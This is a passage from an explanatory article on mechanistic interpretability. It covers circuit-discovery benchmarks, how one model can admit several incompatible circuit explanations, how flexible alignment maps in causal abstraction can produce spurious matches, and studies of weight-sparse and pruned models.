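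Some of the variation reflects real differences between prompts. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found that sentence templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. They doubt that researchers can find one comprehensive circuit for a task with countless possible phrasings. Méloux and colleagues found a higher overlap, 0.799, after paraphrasing prompts. But they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and averaging can hide groups like those Wu and colleagues found by comparing circuits for single prompts.

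*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows how this can affect faithfulness. One circuit, which contained 5% of GPT-2's connections, was found on sentences about two people. Its faithfulness score was 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people.

### Benchmarks and a known circuit

Mueller and colleagues compared discovery methods on four tasks and four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each method ranked a model's connections, and the researchers measured the faithfulness of circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of those connections. Their distance score is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 across all circuit sizes, so 0 is best.

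They also trained a model to do the John and Mary task with a circuit they had chosen, which let them check the rankings directly. The accuracy in the table is the probability that a random connection from the true circuit ranks above a random one from outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy on the known circuit | Distance, GPT-2 small | Distance, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
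| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient attribution | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gradient attribution, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The distances are for the John and Mary task. Integrated gradients over inputs did best overall on the benchmark. Exact patching did best on GPT-2 small but did worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few prompts, and that patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

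Faithfulness was also an unreliable guide to the true circuit. Gradient attribution with mean ablation did slightly better on the known circuit than the version that used matched prompts, but its distance on GPT-2 small was almost ten times as large. Part of that gap comes from the benchmark, which itself ablates with matched prompts. The result shows that the two measures can disagree, but one known circuit in a specially trained model isn't enough to decide which to trust.

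The distance score also depends mostly on large circuits, although people are most likely to understand the smallest ones. A method would score only about 0.015 if its circuits recovered nothing with up to 1% of the connections but everything with 2% or more. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the score also penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the task, because including them early lowers faithfulness.

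*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark. Some entrants did particularly well by combining several methods, and others by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

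## Can different circuits pass the same tests?

Even when a circuit outperforms random circuits and random networks, other circuits may pass the same tests. Researchers call an explanation non-identifiable when the evidence can't distinguish it from incompatible alternatives. This is easiest to see in very small networks, where researchers can check every possible circuit.

### Six circuits in a network of four units

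Suppose a network has to decide whether exactly one of two inputs is on, where 1 means on and 0 means off. It has four hidden units:

u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

u₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

u₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Its output is y = u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − 2u₄, and it answers "yes" if y is above 0.5. Keeping some units and setting the others to zero gives 16 possible circuits. Six of them, including the whole network, give the right answer for all four input combinations. The two smallest have no units in common. One contains u₁ and u₂, which detect when one input is larger than the other. The other contains u₃ and u₄, which add up the inputs and cancel the total if both are on.

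| Inputs | u₁ + u₂ | u₃ − 2u₄ | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last two rows fall outside the task, and each rules out one of the two small circuits. If we also add the inputs 0 and 2, only the whole network is left. The completeness test would also reject the smaller circuits, since the network still works without u₁ and u₂, or without u₃ and u₄.

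Even if we know which units matter, we may not know what they represent. On the four ordinary inputs, u₃ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. We could describe it as counting the input bits that are on, or as detecting that at least one is on. Swapping its value between any two of these four inputs gives the answer both descriptions predict.

Méloux and colleagues also searched exhaustively, using very small networks trained on logical functions. They found non-identifiability at every stage, from choosing the circuit to saying what it computes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes the resulting relationship between algorithms and circuits as many-to-many.

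Comparing outputs can't always show which mechanism produced them, even with unlimited inputs. For example, given a list of ten whole numbers from 1 to 10, a program could check that each number appears exactly once by sorting the list or by looking for duplicates, and both methods would always give the same answer.

*Which Circuit is it?*, a 2026 series of posts, compares candidate circuits in a small trained network. Two candidates matched the network's outputs about equally well, even with noisy or unusual inputs. In *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, changing neurons inside the candidates slightly favoured one of them, but extreme changes to the neurons outside them made both fail.

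*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports that the two candidate circuits also tied on tests of whether each was sufficient and necessary. Testing the neurons outside each circuit favoured one candidate, but several versions of that candidate, with the same neurons and different connections, all received the same scores.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

The problem is worse when researchers can choose how to translate a network's activations into the steps of an algorithm. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing such translations. A researcher replaces the value of one step of the algorithm with its value on another input, makes the corresponding replacement in the network, and checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The network may spread this value over many neurons, so the researcher first transforms the activations with an invertible function,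 called an alignment map. After replacing some of the transformed coordinates, the researcher reverses the transformation and runs the rest of the network. In distributed alignment search, the alignment map is usually a rotation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

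- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values from real inputs. For example, suppose the transformed activation is (0, 0) for one input and (1, 1) for another. Swapping the first coordinate can give (1, 0), which may not correspond to any real input. An unrestricted map can translate (1, 0) back into an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm predicts, and it can do the same for every other pair of inputs, much like a lookup table.

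A linear map is more constrained. Because (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (0, 0) + (1, 1), the two activations created by swapping must have the same sum as the two original ones, so the map can't assign them independently.

Sutter and colleagues also trained complex maps on real networks. For one task, completing sentences such as those about John and Mary, they tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters against an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. They measured accuracy as the share of swaps that gave the algorithm's answer. The maps reached near-perfect accuracy even on models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, so the maps must have supplied much of the computation.

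The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

Such a map can exist but be hard to find or fail on new data. On a separate task, comparing pairs of objects, the complex maps stayed near 50% accuracy for one of three algorithms. On the name task, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. This is a good reason to test a map on new kinds of input, not just new combinations of familiar ones.

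### Does restricting the map help?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares the theorem to an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. Geiger and colleagues reply that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a set of permitted maps. They accept that even an unrestricted map could in principle give a researcher precise control over the network. But they don't think every such map explains much, because we usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new situations.

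For example, suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can judge whether those two answers are the same. If the child has learned a general method, that method should also work for arrows pointing up or down. A complicated map fitted to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect it to work for arrows. Geiger and colleagues think linear maps may be more likely to capture how a network itself uses information, but they expect the right restriction on the maps to vary between systems and tasks.

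Linear maps can also mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. Their method can join two directions that the model normally uses for unrelated purposes. In an invented example, let d be −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and let s make the next verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. Both sentences have singular subjects, so s is −1 in each. Now define

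z₁ = d

z₂ = s − d

For a masculine subject, z₁ is −1 and z₂ is 0. If we replace z₁ with its value from the feminine sentence, which is 1, reversing the transformation gives s = z₂ + z₁ = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The swap makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", although d has no effect on s in the model.

The example resembles the directions found by Makelov and colleagues, but neither part needs to be disconnected or dormant. *Parasite Features* proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output strongly enough. Experiments on Pythia-1B found such a false link between gender and number, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates.

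Using the same kind of map, the researchers found a more plausible feature in Llama 3.1 8B, which seemed to record whether to carry a one in addition. For example, replacing its value for 27 + 64 with its value for 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Yet when the researchers removed both coordinates, the model's accuracy on additions only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model therefore hardly needs them, although other components may have compensated. The researchers could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which suggests that the link came from the map.

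Matching answers also don't show where a network represents each step of an algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that locating the steps requires a separate alignment between the network's variables and the algorithm's.

### Training models with few weights

Another way to reduce the number of explanations is to train models with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

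For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 when everything else was mean-ablated. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. Circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with a similar training loss. Performance dropped severely when the researchers ablated a circuit and kept the rest of the model, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

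One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes (such as single neurons or attention channels) and nine connections. One neuron detects opening quotes, and another distinguishes single quotes from double ones. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections in the full network, including the nine in the circuit.

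Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It estimates the list's nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all previous tokens. If two of the first ten tokens are opening brackets, the average is 0.2. With no more opening brackets, it falls to 0.05 by token 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as flat, and it did, even without pruning.

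This is better evidence than the circuit's loss because the prediction concerns the complete model and inputs outside the original task. But ordinary models with similar abilities made the same mistake. They may use a similar average, or long lists may also be difficult for other reasons.

Sparse training is also very inefficient. Gao and colleagues don't expect it to produce models that rival the most capable ones, and they had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

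### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori repeated much of this work on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model on two language tasks, with mixed results on a third. The circuits looked interpretable, but several checks suggested that they didn't describe what the models were doing.

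As a check, Drori searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The real task, predicting "she" or "he", took about ten nodes to reach a similar loss. The search could assemble a circuit for a rule that the model would not be expected to have learned.

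Parts of the model also worked differently inside the circuits. One attention head normally attended strongly to the name in the sentence, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because it kept only signals that were strong at names and weak elsewhere. In another circuit, a node responded to female names, although it responded to male names in the original model.

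The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The original model got 81% of those sentences right, so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule. Drori repeated the search 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 of the circuits reached the required loss. Many of them followed the second rule and failed almost completely on sentences with two names of the same gender.

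Drori's results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. Drori also used zero ablation, because it usually produced smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori suspects that mean ablation might have been more faithful, but it required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

Layer normalisation may also have made the circuits look too small, because it amplifies whatever is left after an ablation, as it does in self-repair. When Drori kept the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. In one model, this made them generalise better to sentences with two names of the same gender, but in another it made them generalise worse.

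A commenter on the post suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to ablate. This prevents a circuit from passing only because the search removed nodes whose effects cancel. In the network of four units, the circuit of u₁ and u₂ works if we remove both other units, but fails if an adversary removes only u₄. With both inputs on, u₃ then contributes 2 and the network wrongly answers "yes". The circuit of u₃ and u₄ passes this test on the four ordinary inputs. But u₁ and u₂ contribute just as much to the intact network's correct "yes" answers, so u₃ and u₄ are not the whole mechanism even though they pass.

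### More modular weights without smaller circuits

Researchers can also remove weights after training a model normally. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) did this with DeiT-III, an image-classification transformer, and then retrained it to recover some of the lost accuracy. Zhang measured how cleanly the connections in the model's MLPs divided into separate groups, compared with randomly shuffled connections. This score rose from 0.27 to 0.54 when the main method removed 70% of the weights, and to 1.03 when it removed 90%.

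To see whether the computation had also become simpler, Zhang looked for the smallest circuits that could reproduce the model's decisions about each of 100 classes, such as alligators. The comparison avoided some of the problems Drori had found. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's mistakes too, and a limit on normalisation stopped the remaining nodes from gaining strength. Zhang also compared circuits only at the same level of agreement with their models.

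The average circuit contained 15.0% of the original model's roughly 74,000 nodes. Circuits in the pruned models were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes. Retraining explained part of this increase, since circuits grew by 0.24 points when Zhang retrained the original model without pruning it. The pruned circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because the pruned models had far fewer weights overall.

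These results don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues, whose models were sparse during training and could learn different computations, but they do show that sparser weights aren't evidence of simpler circuits. One exception to the increase in circuit size came from a smaller test that replaced ablated activations with those from other images. In that test, the circuits in one of the models with 90% of its weights removed were not clearly larger or smaller than the original ones.

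Zhang also tested the circuits with evidence that hadn't been used to find them. After pruning a model without retraining it, Zhang restored some of the weights from a class's original circuit. This recovered most of the probability that the correct classes had lost. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere recovered far less. The circuits therefore contained weights that their classes depended on, though other circuits might pass the same test.

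### Accepting several explanations or narrowing the set

Having more than one explanation isn't always a problem. In the network of four units, we can describe u₃ as counting inputs or as detecting at least one, and the answers on ordinary inputs are the same either way. Geiger and colleagues' view supports accepting both descriptions if they correctly predict the interventions we care about. Similarly, we can describe the same calculation in more or less detail without treating only one description as correct.

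This doesn't make Drori's opposite-gender circuits acceptable, because they make wrong predictions about the original model. It also doesn't justify treating two partial circuits as complete alternatives. In the four-unit network, both pairs contribute to the output, so a researcher who reported only one would leave out half of the mechanism. We can accept several explanations only for the inputs and interventions on which they all succeed.

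When explanations conflict, testing them on new inputs is often the simplest way to choose between them. Weights provide other evidence, as in Zhang's restoration test and the scores Turner and colleagues used to measure whether a connection lowers the loss. Comparing a model before and after training can also help. If a map works equally well before and after the model learns a task, we can learn little from its success about what the model learned.

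Sun and Toneva propose comparing the representations of different models without first specifying the algorithm either uses. They alter components of each model that seem irrelevant to the task, which should produce variants that keep the model's algorithm. They then check whether a model's representations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The resulting score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means this comparison can't tell the models apart.

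To test the score, they built transformers that each used one of six known methods to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sorted the list, and two relied on counting. Models that used the same method had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. The score could therefore distinguish between algorithms that always give the same correct answer.

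Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences about John and Mary, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. But in these models, they relied on the published circuits to decide which components they could safely alter. If those circuits omit part of the mechanism, some of the variants may no longer use the original model's algorithm, and that error would carry over into the scores.
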